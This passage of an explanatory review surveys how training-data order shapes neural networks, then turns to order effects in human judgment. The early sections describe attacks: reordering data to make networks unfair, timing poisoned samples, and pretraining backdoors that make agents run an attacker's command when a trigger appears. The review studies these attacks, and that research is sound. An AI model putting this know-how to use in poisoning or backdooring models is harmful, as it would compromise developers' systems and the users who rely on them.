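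Some evidence also suggests that a permutation can influence what a network learns internally. In one condition of LeDoux's addition experiment, the examples were sorted by the remainder of the first number after division by 99, in the same order every epoch. The network learned to represent numbers as waves with a main frequency of 101, which is close to 9,973 divided by 99, and the same frequency appeared with every random seed tested. The network could only have learned that 99 was special from the order, so someone checking the examples one by one would not have found this structure. Still, the structure is harmless, the model is tiny, and the result is far from a backdoor.

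### One epoch's order and group fairness

Changing the order of the training data alone can make a network less fair. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained small networks with a single hidden layer to predict from survey data whether a person earns at least $50,000. They measured unfairness by *average odds*, the average of two gaps between women and men, one in how often the network correctly identifies high earners and the other in how often it mistakes other people for high earners.

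This measure varies a lot between training runs because the data is shuffled differently. Ganesh and colleagues trained 50 networks with the same sequence of shuffles but different starting parameters, and the networks' fairness scores rose and fell almost together from epoch to epoch, with an average correlation of 0.94. With the same starting parameters and different shuffles, the correlation was 0.04. High-earning women were the smallest group in the data, and the share of them whose predicted class changed at some point late in training was almost twice that of any other group.

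Ganesh and colleagues next tested how quickly order takes effect. They collected 1,000 snapshots of networks from different runs and different stages of late training, and trained them all on the same sequence of batches, copied from the end of the fairest epoch of a separate run. The snapshots moved towards the same good fairness score, whatever their history. Batches from the end of the least fair epoch moved them towards the same bad score. Both shifts happened within one epoch of 1,070 batches.

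Those closing batches came from ordinary random shuffles that happened to turn out well or badly. An attacker who can only choose a random seed is therefore more worrying than the accuracy results suggested. Such an attacker could try many seeds on a copy of the task and submit one whose final epoch produces an unusually unfair model. The 0.94 correlation implies that the seed would have much the same effect on a network with different starting parameters.

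An attacker who can arrange the data freely has more control. Ganesh and colleagues fixed the ratio of high to low earners among women in the later batches and put the remaining women at the start of the epoch, so every woman still appeared exactly once. Suppose the data contains 300 high-earning women and 700 low-earning women. For a one-to-one ratio, 400 of the low earners go first and the epoch ends with 300 of each. For a one-to-three ratio, 67 of the high earners go first and the epoch ends with 233 high earners and 700 low earners.

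One epoch of this ordering shifted accuracy between groups in 50 networks that had already finished learning. Overall accuracy changed little unless the ratio was extreme. The one-to-one ending made the networks about as fair as established methods for reducing bias do, while the one-to-three ending made them less fair than ordinary training does. The unfair order also increased bias in networks trained with two of those methods, though one of the two, a training objective that penalises gaps between groups, limited the increase.

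In the same experiment, Ganesh and colleagues combined the balanced ending with *reweighing*, a correction that gives extra weight to under-represented combinations of group and outcome. Together, the two overcorrected, and the network became unfair to the majority group.

This is better evidence for manipulation by order alone than the backdoors are, because no data is repeated or left out. But if the last batches override whatever came before, one more ordinary epoch should largely undo the damage, so the attacker has to control the end of training. The manipulation experiments used small networks, and it is unclear how far the result carries over to large ones.

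### Where poisoned examples do the most harm

If late batches can override earlier ones, poisoned examples should do the most harm at the end of training. The fine-tuning experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* only partly support this. A hundred or more poisoned samples worked very well at the end, but twenty were enough only at the start. The researchers suspect that the clean fine-tuning beforehand made the model harder to poison, though they admit they have no good explanation for this. Their suspicion is supported by the fact that fewer poisoned samples were enough at the end when the whole run had 1,000 samples instead of 10,000. The evidence that poison works at the start is also a little shaky, since the same paper elsewhere calls poison at the beginning "mostly ineffective".

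Late examples have an advantage only if the training steps are still large enough when they arrive. Those runs used a constant learning rate. When the learning rate fell steadily during fine-tuning, poison at the end was much less successful, because by then each example hardly changed the model.

Later training on 100,000 clean samples almost completely removed these early backdoors, regardless of how many poisoned samples had been used.

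Position made less difference in *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a language model learns from a large amount of text. The researchers took a 6.9-billion-parameter model after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 pretraining batches. They gave each version the same poisoned batches, which taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. At the same learning rate, all three learned the backdoor after about four batches, so the amount of earlier clean training didn't matter.

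Further clean pretraining weakened this backdoor only slowly. The poisoned model at first sometimes responded to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, but it quickly stopped doing so with clean training. An early backdoor may therefore be somewhat weaker by the end of training but harder to detect.

When more of each batch was poisoned, the model also needed more poisoned samples in total to learn the backdoor. The researchers suggest that a model has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data, and packing the samples together leaves fewer of those steps. This would help explain why spreading the poison evenly worked best in fine-tuning. It also means that someone who controls the order of a dataset could make another person's poison more or less effective without adding any.

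### From pretraining into deployed agents

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers train it further to follow instructions and behave well. This stage, called *post-training*, comes after any poison in the pretraining text, so it would clean the model if later data simply overrode earlier data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* simulated post-training and found that it mostly did clean the model. Training on German questions with English answers brought the success rate of the language-switching backdoor in the 6.9-billion-parameter model close to zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that the researchers had poisoned during fine-tuning, about 100 such samples cut the success rate to below 30%.

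In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found much greater persistence. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, of which 0.1% was poison at random positions. Three stages of clean post-training then turned each model into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command when the trigger appeared. Hu and colleagues counted the attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

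| Model size | Trigger made of ordinary text | Trigger made of a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Post-training hardly changed the strongest backdoor, which was at 92.0% after the first clean stage and 92.7% after the last. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. With 1/200 as much poisoned data, one run of the largest model still produced the command on 1.4% of prompts containing the rare trigger.

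The two studies differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. The simulated post-training taught the model the exact opposite of the backdoor, whereas Hu and colleagues' clean data had no particular bearing on it. Hu and colleagues also used far more poison, roughly half a million documents at the 0.1% rate. The content of those documents also mattered, since writing them differently cut success in the largest model from 92.7% to 3.2% with the ordinary-text trigger. An early example can apparently keep its influence through a lot of later training if nothing in that training contradicts it.

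Hu and colleagues did not vary where the poison was placed, so their results don't show whether poison near the end of pretraining would have survived better than poison near the start. They also point out that many developers now add a phase of training on high-quality data after pretraining, and that nobody knows how this phase would affect the backdoor.

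## Does a good teaching order help a neural network, and which moments count most?

Machine-learning researchers have long hoped to help neural networks learn by choosing the order of their training examples, as teachers do with lessons. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed the best-known version of this idea, *curriculum learning*, in 2009. The network trains on easy examples first and harder ones later, which should help it learn faster and end up more accurate. But a *curriculum* can be any deliberate training order, and some researchers have reported gains from *anti-curriculum learning*, which puts the hardest examples first. If both orders seem to help, the gains may come from something other than the order.

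### Thousands of orderings of the same images

In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image networks to test whether a good teaching order helps. They sorted the images by how reliably networks classify each one when it is left out of their training data. A *pacing function* set how much of the sorted list was available at each point in training, and the network drew random batches from that part. They tried 180 pacing functions with three orders (easy first, hard first and random) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

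The random order is the important control, because a growing pool of images changes how often each image appears as well as the sequence. One of the pacing functions tested draws only from the first 20% of the list for the first 80% of training, and from the whole list after that. In a run as long as 100 ordinary epochs, images in the starting pool appear about 420 times each and the rest about 20 times. If a curriculum beats ordinary training, the cause could be either the repetition or the order.

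Picking the best of 180 curricula will produce an apparent improvement by luck. Wu and colleagues therefore ran ordinary training 540 times, split the runs into 180 groups of three, and used the best group average as a baseline. Against it, no order gave a statistically significant improvement, and random order did at least as well as the other two orders.

This may be because networks already learn in a fairly fixed order. Wu and colleagues trained many types of network on shuffled data and found that similar networks learned the images in a similar order. An easy-first curriculum left this order mostly unchanged, though a hard-first one made networks learn the difficult images sooner. A teacher who presents easy images first may only be reproducing the order the network would have followed anyway.

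Easy-first order did help when Wu and colleagues cut training from the equivalent of 100 epochs to five or one, and when some of the labels were wrong. Mislabelled images tend to look difficult, so an easy-first order probably keeps many of them out of training for a while. Hard-first order helped in neither case.

### Sorting text for language models

The exception for short training matters for language models, which often see most of their pretraining text only once. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained a half-billion-parameter model seven times on the same 10 billion tokens, once in shuffled order and once sorted by each of six measures of difficulty. For five of the six measures, the sorted run had a higher average score on eight benchmarks than the shuffled run until about 4 billion tokens. After that the lead mostly narrowed, and by the end the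 sorted runs were level with the shuffled one or slightly ahead.

Ordering texts by the diversity of their vocabulary worked best. The resulting model's best score was 1.8% above the shuffled model's best, and it needed 17.9% fewer training steps. Sorting by length did about as well with 27.5% fewer steps. But each ordering was run only once, and these are the two best of six measures at their best checkpoints, so some of the advantage is probably the kind of luck that Wu and colleagues corrected for. Zhang and colleagues report larger reductions, up to 45% fewer steps, but their experiments drew each run's text from a larger pool. The runs didn't all use the same text, so they can't isolate the effect of order.

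In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) ran a much longer test, with 300 billion tokens. They sorted fixed samples of text from low to high by each of three scores: the age at which people typically learn the words, how common the words are, and *verb variation*, which is the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number of verbs. They trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on each of the three orders and on shuffled text, but trained a model with a billion parameters only on the verb-variation order and on shuffled text.

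The curricula helped the smaller models late in training. The orders gave similar losses up to about 60 billion tokens, but the small models trained on shuffled text later got worse, and their output layers depended on fewer and fewer independent directions. Small models trained on sorted text largely avoided this. The difference in the output layers almost disappeared at 410 million parameters, and Elgaar and Amiri don't take their billion-parameter runs as evidence of a lasting advantage in larger models.

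They also tested whether the direction of the sorting mattered by training a 31-million-parameter model on the verb-variation order in reverse. The model was less accurate than with the original order through most of training, and it lost the late advantage over shuffled text. Its output layer was still in better condition than with shuffling. Direction therefore matters for accuracy, but some of the benefit to the output layer seems to come from sorting the text in either direction.

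Sorting by difficulty also sorts by source, so it is hard to tell which of the two the models were responding to. The word-frequency order put more code from GitHub and answers from StackExchange near the beginning, more medical abstracts in the middle and more general web pages at the end. Elgaar and Amiri suggest sorting within each source, which would keep the mix of sources constant and separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of source. The difficulty scores are also unreliable at the extremes. Text with very low verb variation includes web-page markup, and text with very high verb variation includes bilingual lists of verbs.

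The average results hide larger effects on particular skills. The table gives accuracy on two grammar tests at the end of training.

| Model size | Questions with "wh" words: verb variation | Same test: shuffled | Superlative quantifiers: word frequency | Same test: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 54.6% | 42.4% | 35.5% | 61.9% |
| 70 million | 77.5% | 63.9% | 43.8% | 75.5% |
| 410 million | 82.2% | 83.7% | 89.1% | 85.6% |

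In the smaller models, one training order raised scores on a grammatical construction by more than ten points, and another lowered scores on a different construction by about thirty. Elgaar and Amiri chose these tests because they showed large differences, so the figures exaggerate the typical effect. Still, a sender might be able to weaken one skill in a small model by changing only the order of its training data.

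### When ending on the hard examples works

Curricula are also common in fine-tuning, where their effect depends on the task. In *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, Ding and Ye (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on Sudoku, arithmetic word problems and programming. They compared an easy-to-hard order with random sampling and with a mixed schedule that replaced half the examples at each stage of the curriculum with random ones.

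| Task | Easy to hard | Mixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| Word problems | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
| Programming | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

Ding and Ye explain this by asking what training on hard examples does to the easy ones. Write *g*<sub>i</sub> for the gradient on examples of difficulty *i*. To first order, a training step on difficulty *j* lowers the loss on difficulty *i* by the learning rate times the dot product *g*<sub>i</sub> · *g*<sub>j</sub>. Dividing by what a step on difficulty *i* itself would achieve gives the *relative transfer*:

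$$\text{Re}(i,j) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{g_i \cdot g_i}$$

If the easy gradient is (2, 0) and the hard one is (1, 3), relative transfer from hard to easy is 2/4 = 0.5, so a step on hard examples helps the easy ones half as much as a step on easy examples would. If the hard gradient is (−1, 3), relative transfer is −0.5, and each step on hard examples undoes some of the earlier learning.

In Sudoku, training on the hardest puzzles strongly helped the model solve easier ones, so a curriculum could end with hard puzzles without the model losing its earlier skills. Transfer was much weaker in the other two tasks, where the model needed to revisit easier material. Ding and Ye used the measure to decide how much easier material to bring back at each stage, and their results of 23.1%, 42.8% and 61.9% beat all the fixed schedules. Some of that improvement comes from changing how often examples appear,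 which a sender who can only reorder them could not do.

### Why a hostile order has more room than a helpful one

These gains are much smaller than the damage from the attacks of Shumailov and colleagues, which regrouped examples and left image networks close to random guessing. This is partly because a network that scores 90% after ordinary shuffling can gain at most ten points from a better order, but can lose eighty before it reaches chance on a ten-class task. Ordinary shuffling also cancels most order effects, which leaves a teacher little harm to undo.

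Hard-first training was almost harmless in Wu and colleagues' experiments, even though one of the hostile orders also runs from high loss to low and both teams used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The main difference is probably how the batches were made. Wu and colleagues drew each batch at random from a pool that usually grew to include every example, so each batch stayed varied, whereas the attack cut the sorted list into batches in every epoch. The networks and training settings also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

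Sorted batches aren't always destructive, however. Elgaar and Amiri trained their models on fully sorted text and saw no collapse. Texts with similar verb variation can still differ in topic, vocabulary and style, so a model can learn from a batch of them much of what it would learn from a random batch. Sorting did far more harm in LeDoux's addition experiment, where each batch covered only a few of the possible answers. In terms of relative transfer, a sorted order should do the most harm when training on each group of examples undoes what the model learned from the others. Nobody seems to have tested that prediction by searching for the most harmful order of clean text. The reversed verb-variation run comes closest among these experiments, and it mainly lost the benefit of the original order.

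### How much each moment counts

The position weights of the fixed-fraction learner in the first section came from a formula. Something similar is possible for language models, because most developers train them with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that includes *weight decay*. Weight decay shrinks all the parameters slightly at each step. If η<sub>t</sub> is the learning rate at step *t*, λ is the weight decay, and *u*<sub>t</sub> is the adjustment that Adam computes from recent gradients, the update is

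$$\theta_t = (1 - \eta_t\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} - \eta_t u_t$$

This is the fixed-fraction rule again, with the fraction α<sub>t</sub> = η<sub>t</sub>λ and the signal −*u*<sub>t</sub>/λ. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, extend this reading of AdamW to learning rates that change during training. The weight of update *i* in the final model is its own fraction times the shrinkage from every later step:

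$$c_i = \eta_i\lambda \prod_{j=i+1}^{T} (1 - \eta_j\lambda)$$

If ηλ stays at 0.1, the last update has a weight of 0.1. An update nine steps earlier has shrunk nine times, to 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.039, so the learner again shows recency. Real values of ηλ are much smaller. With a learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay of 0.1, ηλ is 0.0002, and an update takes about 5,000 further steps to shrink to a little over a third of its original weight.

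Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, so a late update starts out smaller, though it still has little time to shrink. The table compares two runs of five updates with the same average value of ηλ.

| Update | ηλ, constant | Weight | ηλ, falling | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters | – | 0.17 | – | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
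| 3 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

With a constant learning rate the last update counts most, but with a falling rate the third counts most and the last counts least. In general, the weight peaks when the learning rate starts to fall proportionally faster than shrinkage reduces the earlier updates. If the rate falls in a straight line to zero over *T* steps, the peak comes when the fraction of training left is √τ, where τ = 1/(η<sub>max</sub>λ*T*) and η<sub>max</sub> is the starting rate. With η<sub>max</sub>λ = 0.0002 and 50,000 steps, τ is 0.1, so the weight peaks with about 32% of training left.

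The formula treats each update as a fixed quantity, but an update depends on the network's parameters at the time. An early update may not suit the final parameters, in which case its weight overstates how much the final model still benefits from that batch. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) measures what a model has retained by running all its training batches through the finished model again, in their original order, and recording the loss on each. The paper calls the result a *training re-evaluation curve*. A dip in the curve means that the model does better on batches from that part of the run, while a flat curve would mean that it had retained every part equally well.

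They predict the shape of the curve by combining the weight with a correction for staleness:

$$\hat{L}(t) = 1 - c(t)^{p}\, t^{m}$$

Here *t* is the fraction of training completed, *c*(*t*) is the weight after rescaling, and *p* is fixed at 0.5. The factor *t*<sup>m</sup> is small early in training, so early updates hardly lower the curve whatever their weight. A larger *m* extends this effect further into training. Bergsma and colleagues used models with 111 million parameters to work out how *m* depends on the training settings, then predicted the curves of models with up to 3.3 billion parameters. The predicted shapes correlated with the measured ones at about 0.98. A developer, or an attacker who knows the settings, could therefore estimate before a run starts which part of it will be most influential.

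### Moving the same data through ten positions

A low point on the curve means good retention, but it isn't necessarily the best place for valuable data. To test whether it is, Bergsma and colleagues trained models with 610 million parameters on 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of a blend with much more code. For each learning-rate schedule, they trained ten models, placing the code-heavy block in a different tenth of the run each time, and measured the loss on new code-heavy text.

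The experiments used three learning-rate schedules. One cut the rate to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps, one lowered it steadily to 10%, and one lowered it steadily to zero. Under all three, the best position for the code-heavy block was where the curve was lowest. With the sudden cut, that position was before the cut, since afterwards each batch could move the parameters only slightly. This was true even though the ordinary training loss falls quickly after the cut, which makes the final stretch look like a good time to learn something new.

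When the learning rate decayed to zero, the curve reached its lowest point slightly before the end and then rose. *Straight to Zero* reports the same pattern in another experiment. Models whose rate stayed constant or fell only to 10% fitted the last batches unusually closely, while a model whose rate fell to zero did not. Decay to zero also gave the lowest loss on new text in most of the paper's comparisons. Developers who adopt it for performance therefore also reduce the influence of the final batches. This agrees with the earlier finding that late poison works less well under a falling learning rate.

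The curve may also explain a result from Meta's Llama 3 models. Finishing training on mathematics problems greatly improved the scores of the 8-billion-parameter model but not those of the 405-billion-parameter one. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model's final phase covered 40 million tokens in batches of 16 million, or about three updates, with a learning rate already close to zero. Little of that data could have affected the model. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the larger model may also have had less to learn from school-level problems.

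In a final test, they continued training a 3.9-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on 900 billion tokens. At all three learning rates they tried, mathematics-heavy text worked better when placed halfway through the extra training than at the end. The effect was small, which is unsurprising because the text made up only 0.14% of all training. At the highest learning rate, the model ended up worse than before the extra training, even with the text in the better position.

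### Choosing the data order and the learning rate together

Many developers save their best data for the end of pretraining, in a phase they call *mid-training*, and lower the learning rate at the same time. The weights above suggest that these two practices conflict. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that this conflict explains the limited gains earlier researchers found when they sorted text from low quality to high. Their experiments used models with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens.

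*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes language models built at the video company Bilibili, includes a smaller comparison. The researchers raised the share of carefully selected text over the last 10% of training under two learning-rate schedules. This gave the best average score of the four runs when the learning rate stayed constant until that final stretch and then fell. It slightly lowered the score when the learning rate fell gradually throughout training. The researchers suspect that, in the second case, the model needed time to adapt to the new text and the learning rate was already too low.

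*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tests the interaction more thoroughly, with over 250 runs. The main model had 630 million parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens, a fixed share of which was mathematics. The runs compared saving all the mathematics for the end with starting it earlier and mixing it with web text, to find which placement gave the lowest final loss on mathematics.

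Saving the mathematics for the end worked best with a constant learning rate. When the only change was to make the rate fall throughout the phase, mixing the mathematics in earlier worked better. If the mathematics makes up a tenth of the tokens, a pure block of it occupies the last tenth of the phase, when a rate falling steadily towards zero averages only 5% of its starting value. If it is mixed half and half with web text, it occupies the last fifth, where the average is 10%. The model then takes larger steps on the mathematics but has more opportunity to forget it afterwards. With a constant rate, starting earlier increases the forgetting without making the steps larger.

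Results were best when the learning rate stayed high as the mathematics was introduced and fell only near the end. In all 19 sets of runs that varied the timing, the best decay lasted for 10% to 40% of the period in which the model saw mathematics.

Batch size offers another way to control the weights. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, analyse a simplified linear model in which poor data has noisier labels than good data. Noise that enters at time *t* partly fades before the end of training at time *T*, and a function *K*(*T* − *t*) describes how much survives. For a batch size *b*(*t*), the value of placing a good example at time *t* is proportional to

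$$\frac{K(T-t)}{b(t)^2}$$

If the batch size is constant, this is largest at the end, so good data belongs there. But if the batch size grows in proportion to √*K*(*T* − *t*), the value is the same at every moment, and the position of the good data doesn't affect the expected final error. The averaging learner in the first section was unaffected by order for a similar reason. In Zhu and colleagues' model, this growing batch size is best when noise is the main obstacle and the schedule doesn't adapt to data quality.

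For real models, they recommend cutting the batch size when the good data arrives, to get more updates from the same number of tokens, and raising it again at the end to average out noise. On a model with 15 billion parameters, this raised average benchmark scores by 1.7 points over a constant learning rate with late decay, and by 3.0 points over gradual decay. These gains come from the training schedule, since the comparison is between ways of processing the good data once it arrives.

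No position in a training run is always the most powerful for manipulation, so a sender who controls the order needs to know the learning-rate schedule. Someone who controls only the schedule can shift influence from one part of the data to another, and an audit of the training data and its order would not detect this.

### A record of when the model learned something

Training order also leaves a trace inside the finished model. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model on six sets of questions and answers about famous people, one set after another. They replaced the names with random aliases so that the model could not use what it already knew. Then they asked the model about the aliases and recorded its *activations*, the internal numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

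The average activations for the six sets lay roughly along a straight line, in the order of training. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations, could tell aliases in the first set from those in the last with about 90% accuracy, including aliases it had never seen. With a little further training, the model itself could report with about 80% accuracy which stage an unfamiliar test alias came from. The probes did no better than chance when the model had trained on all six sets mixed from the start, so the signal came from the order.

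The position along the line mostly reflects how recently the model was trained on a set. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model again on an early set, that set moved to the most recent end. Longer training on a set also moved it toward that end. But recency can't be the whole explanation, because the trace remained after 30 more epochs on a shuffled mixture of all six sets, when the model had trained on all of them equally recently. Probe accuracy fell to about 63%, still well above the 50% expected from guessing.

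The six sets concerned different people and never contradicted each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model gives more weight to newer material than to older material. It does suggest a way to investigate a suspicious training run. The direction that separated the last two sets also put the earlier four in the right order, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues think someone who can fine-tune a model might be able to recover information about the order of its pretraining data.

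## How does the order of evidence sway people?

In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch read a group of students six words describing an unnamed person: intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious. Another group heard the same words in reverse order. The students who heard "intelligent" first formed the better impression. This greater influence of early information is called primacy. Asch thought the opening words changed the meaning of the later ones. For example, "critical" can suggest good judgement in someone intelligent and spite in someone envious.

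Other psychologists repeated the experiment with many lists and often found primacy. But it disappeared in Norman Anderson's experiments when participants had to recall the words as well as judge the person. This suggests that people had been paying less attention as the list went on, which is a simpler explanation than Asch's. When participants in other experiments gave a new rating after every word, the last words had the most influence.

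Psychologists use the term *response mode* for when a person states a belief. The person can do so *step by step*, after every item of evidence, or only once, at the *end of the sequence*.

### The belief-adjustment model

In 1992 Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published a model intended to predict when people show primacy and when they show recency. White, Pothos and Jarrett (2020), in *The cost of asking*, restate its equations. If *S*<sub>k</sub> is a person's belief after *k* items, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

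$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k\,[\,s(x_k) - R\,]$$

Here *s*(*x*<sub>k</sub>) is the value the person gives to the new item, *R* is the reference point they compare it with, and *w*<sub>k</sub> determines how far they adjust. That weight depends on the current belief and on which way the item points:

$$w_k = \begin{cases} \alpha\, S_{k-1} & \text{if } s(x_k) \le R \\ \beta\,(1 - S_{k-1}) & \text{if } s(x_k) > R \end{cases}$$

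The numbers α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure a person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence, respectively. The weights produce a *contrast effect*. According to Ibrahim and Shehata's *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, the stronger a belief is, the more negative information reduces it and the less positive information increases it.

Suppose someone's belief starts at 0.5, both sensitivities are 1, the reference point is 0, and the two items are worth +0.5 and −0.5. If the positive item comes first, it has a weight of 0.5 and raises the belief to 0.75. The negative item then has a weight of 0.75, so it lowers the belief by 0.375, to 0.375. In the reverse order, the belief falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. The later item has more influence in both orders, so the model produces a recency effect.

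The size of the gap follows a simple rule. For a positive item worth *p* and a negative one worth −*n*, working through both orders gives

$$S_{\text{negative, positive}} - S_{\text{positive, negative}} = \alpha\beta\,p\,n$$

The starting belief cancels out, so it does not affect the gap between the two orders. Two strong items that conflict produce a large gap, while two conflicting items worth 0.1 each produce a gap of at most 0.01. If both items point the same way, there is no gap. For positive items, this is because each one multiplies the remaining doubt, 1 − *S*, by 1 − β*p*, and the order of multiplication makes no difference.

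That calculation uses one of the model's two ways of encoding evidence. In *evaluation*, a person asks whether an item speaks for or against a claim. Items have values from −1 to +1, and *R* is 0. In *estimation*, a person compares the item with their current belief. Items have values from 0 to 1, *R* is *S*<sub>k−1</sub>, and the update becomes a weighted average:

$$S_k = (1 - w_k)\,S_{k-1} + w_k\, s(x_k)$$

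This is the fixed-fraction rule from the first section, except that the fraction now changes with the belief.

The encoding matters when items agree but differ in strength. Suppose a person with a belief of 0.5 receives two favourable items, one at 0.9 and one at 0.6, and encodes them by estimation. If the strong item comes first, the belief rises to 0.70, and the weak one then lowers it to 0.63 because 0.6 is below the current belief. If the weak item comes first, the belief rises to 0.55 and then to 0.71. With evaluation, a weak favourable item always raises the belief a little, and both orders lead to the same final belief.

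Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993) tested this part of the model with evaluation tasks in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*. Conflicting items produced recency, and the effect was larger when the items were further apart in value, as the model predicts. But the difference in value was the main influence on the size of the effect whether or not the items conflicted. That contradicts the evaluation form, in which items that agree can't produce an order effect, and looks more like estimation. People may not encode evidence the way a task's wording suggests.

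### Predictions for different tasks

For a single judgment at the end, the model has only one adjustment. In one version the first item serves as the starting point, or anchor, and the person adjusts it towards the combined value of the rest:

$$S_k = s(x_1) + w_k\,[\,s(x_2,\dots,x_k) - R\,]$$

Suppose the two items are worth 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference point is the anchor itself. With a weight of 0.3, the belief ends at 0.66 if the 0.9 comes first and 0.34 if the 0.1 comes first, which is primacy. With a weight of 0.7, the results swap and the person shows recency. The equation by itself therefore doesn't determine which effect occurs. Hogarth and Einhorn had to add assumptions about how people handle different tasks, which led to the following predictions for mixed evidence.

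| Evidence | One judgment at the end | A judgment after every item |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Primacy | Recency |
| Short and complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long (about 17 items or more) | A shift towards primacy | A shift towards primacy |

Many complicated items are hard to hold in mind at once, so the model assumes that people update piece by piece even if nobody asks them to. In a long series they gradually become less sensitive to new items, so α and β shrink and the early evidence keeps more of its influence.

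### Judging guilt one item at a time

Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, compared the two response modes in a single legal task. They gave 159 people a summary of a criminal case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, a British mother whose murder convictions the Court of Appeal overturned in 2003. Participants read four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence, finishing one side's evidence before starting the other's. One group judged the probability of guilt after each item, and the other after each set of four.

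People who judged every item gave an average final probability of guilt of 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence did. Order also affected their verdicts. It had no significant effect on the probabilities or verdicts given by people who judged whole sets. A direct statistical comparison confirmed that the effect of order differed between the groups, which is stronger evidence of a difference than finding a significant effect in only one group.

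The result for whole sets is a problem for the belief-adjustment model, which predicts recency in both groups because the case counts as complex by Hogarth and Einhorn's criteria. People who judged whole sets had also stated a belief halfway through, and would have shown recency if they had treated each set as one large item. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that these participants used all the evidence to build a coherent account of what happened, as in Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's *story model* of juries. They also acknowledge that the task may not have been demanding enough to make people update piecemeal.

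Order still matters under the story model. Pennington and Hastie found that jurors' decisions depended on whether the evidence followed the order of the events or went issue by issue. Chronological order makes a story easier to construct. Qiao and Lagnado kept the items within each set in the same order, so they could test only the effect of which side came last.

In a second study, 93 people judged the first four items one at a time and the last four together. On average, they put the probability of guilt at 61% when the prosecution came last and 55% when the defence did, a difference that was not significant. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency depends on people judging the *late* evidence item by item. These results make a recency effect as large as the earlier 19 points unlikely, but the margin of error still allows one of ten points or more.

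### How people can follow Bayes' rule and still depend on order

Qiao and Lagnado also asked participants how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if not. The ratio of the two answers is the participant's own Bayes factor for that item, which can be used to predict each judgment from the one before. For participants who gave a judgment after each item, the predictions were close to the actual judgments and did not differ significantly from them at any single stage.

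These people could still show recency because order cancels in Bayes' rule only if each item has the same Bayes factor wherever it appears. The two orders ended at probabilities of 0.67 and 0.48, or odds of about 2.0 and 0.92, which differ by a factor of 2.2. Spread over eight items, that is a change of about 10% in each Bayes factor, far too small to detect at a single stage. People may combine evidence reasonably well and still depend on order because their current belief influences how strong the next item seems. Small mistakes in combining the evidence could also add up to the same total, and the results can't rule that out.

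Judgments of whole sets fitted Bayes' rule less well. When the defence evidence came last, participants in the first study put the probability of guilt at 0.50 on average, but Bayes' rule applied to their own answers gave 0.63. In the second study, the figures were 0.55 and 0.70. People may find it hard to judge how likely four items are together, or they may leave out evidence that doesn't fit their story. So the participants who showed no clear order effect did not necessarily follow Bayes' rule more closely.

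Asking people for a judgment can change their next one. White and colleagues studied this *evaluation bias* in workplace surveys with 868 people from 84 organisations. When two questions concern one appealing thing and one unappealing thing, people rate the second more extremely if they have rated the first than if they have only read it. A bad item therefore seems worse after a good one, and vice versa. This should strengthen recency in step-by-step judgments, since each rating increases the next item's influence.

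### Ratings, verdicts and earlier legal studies

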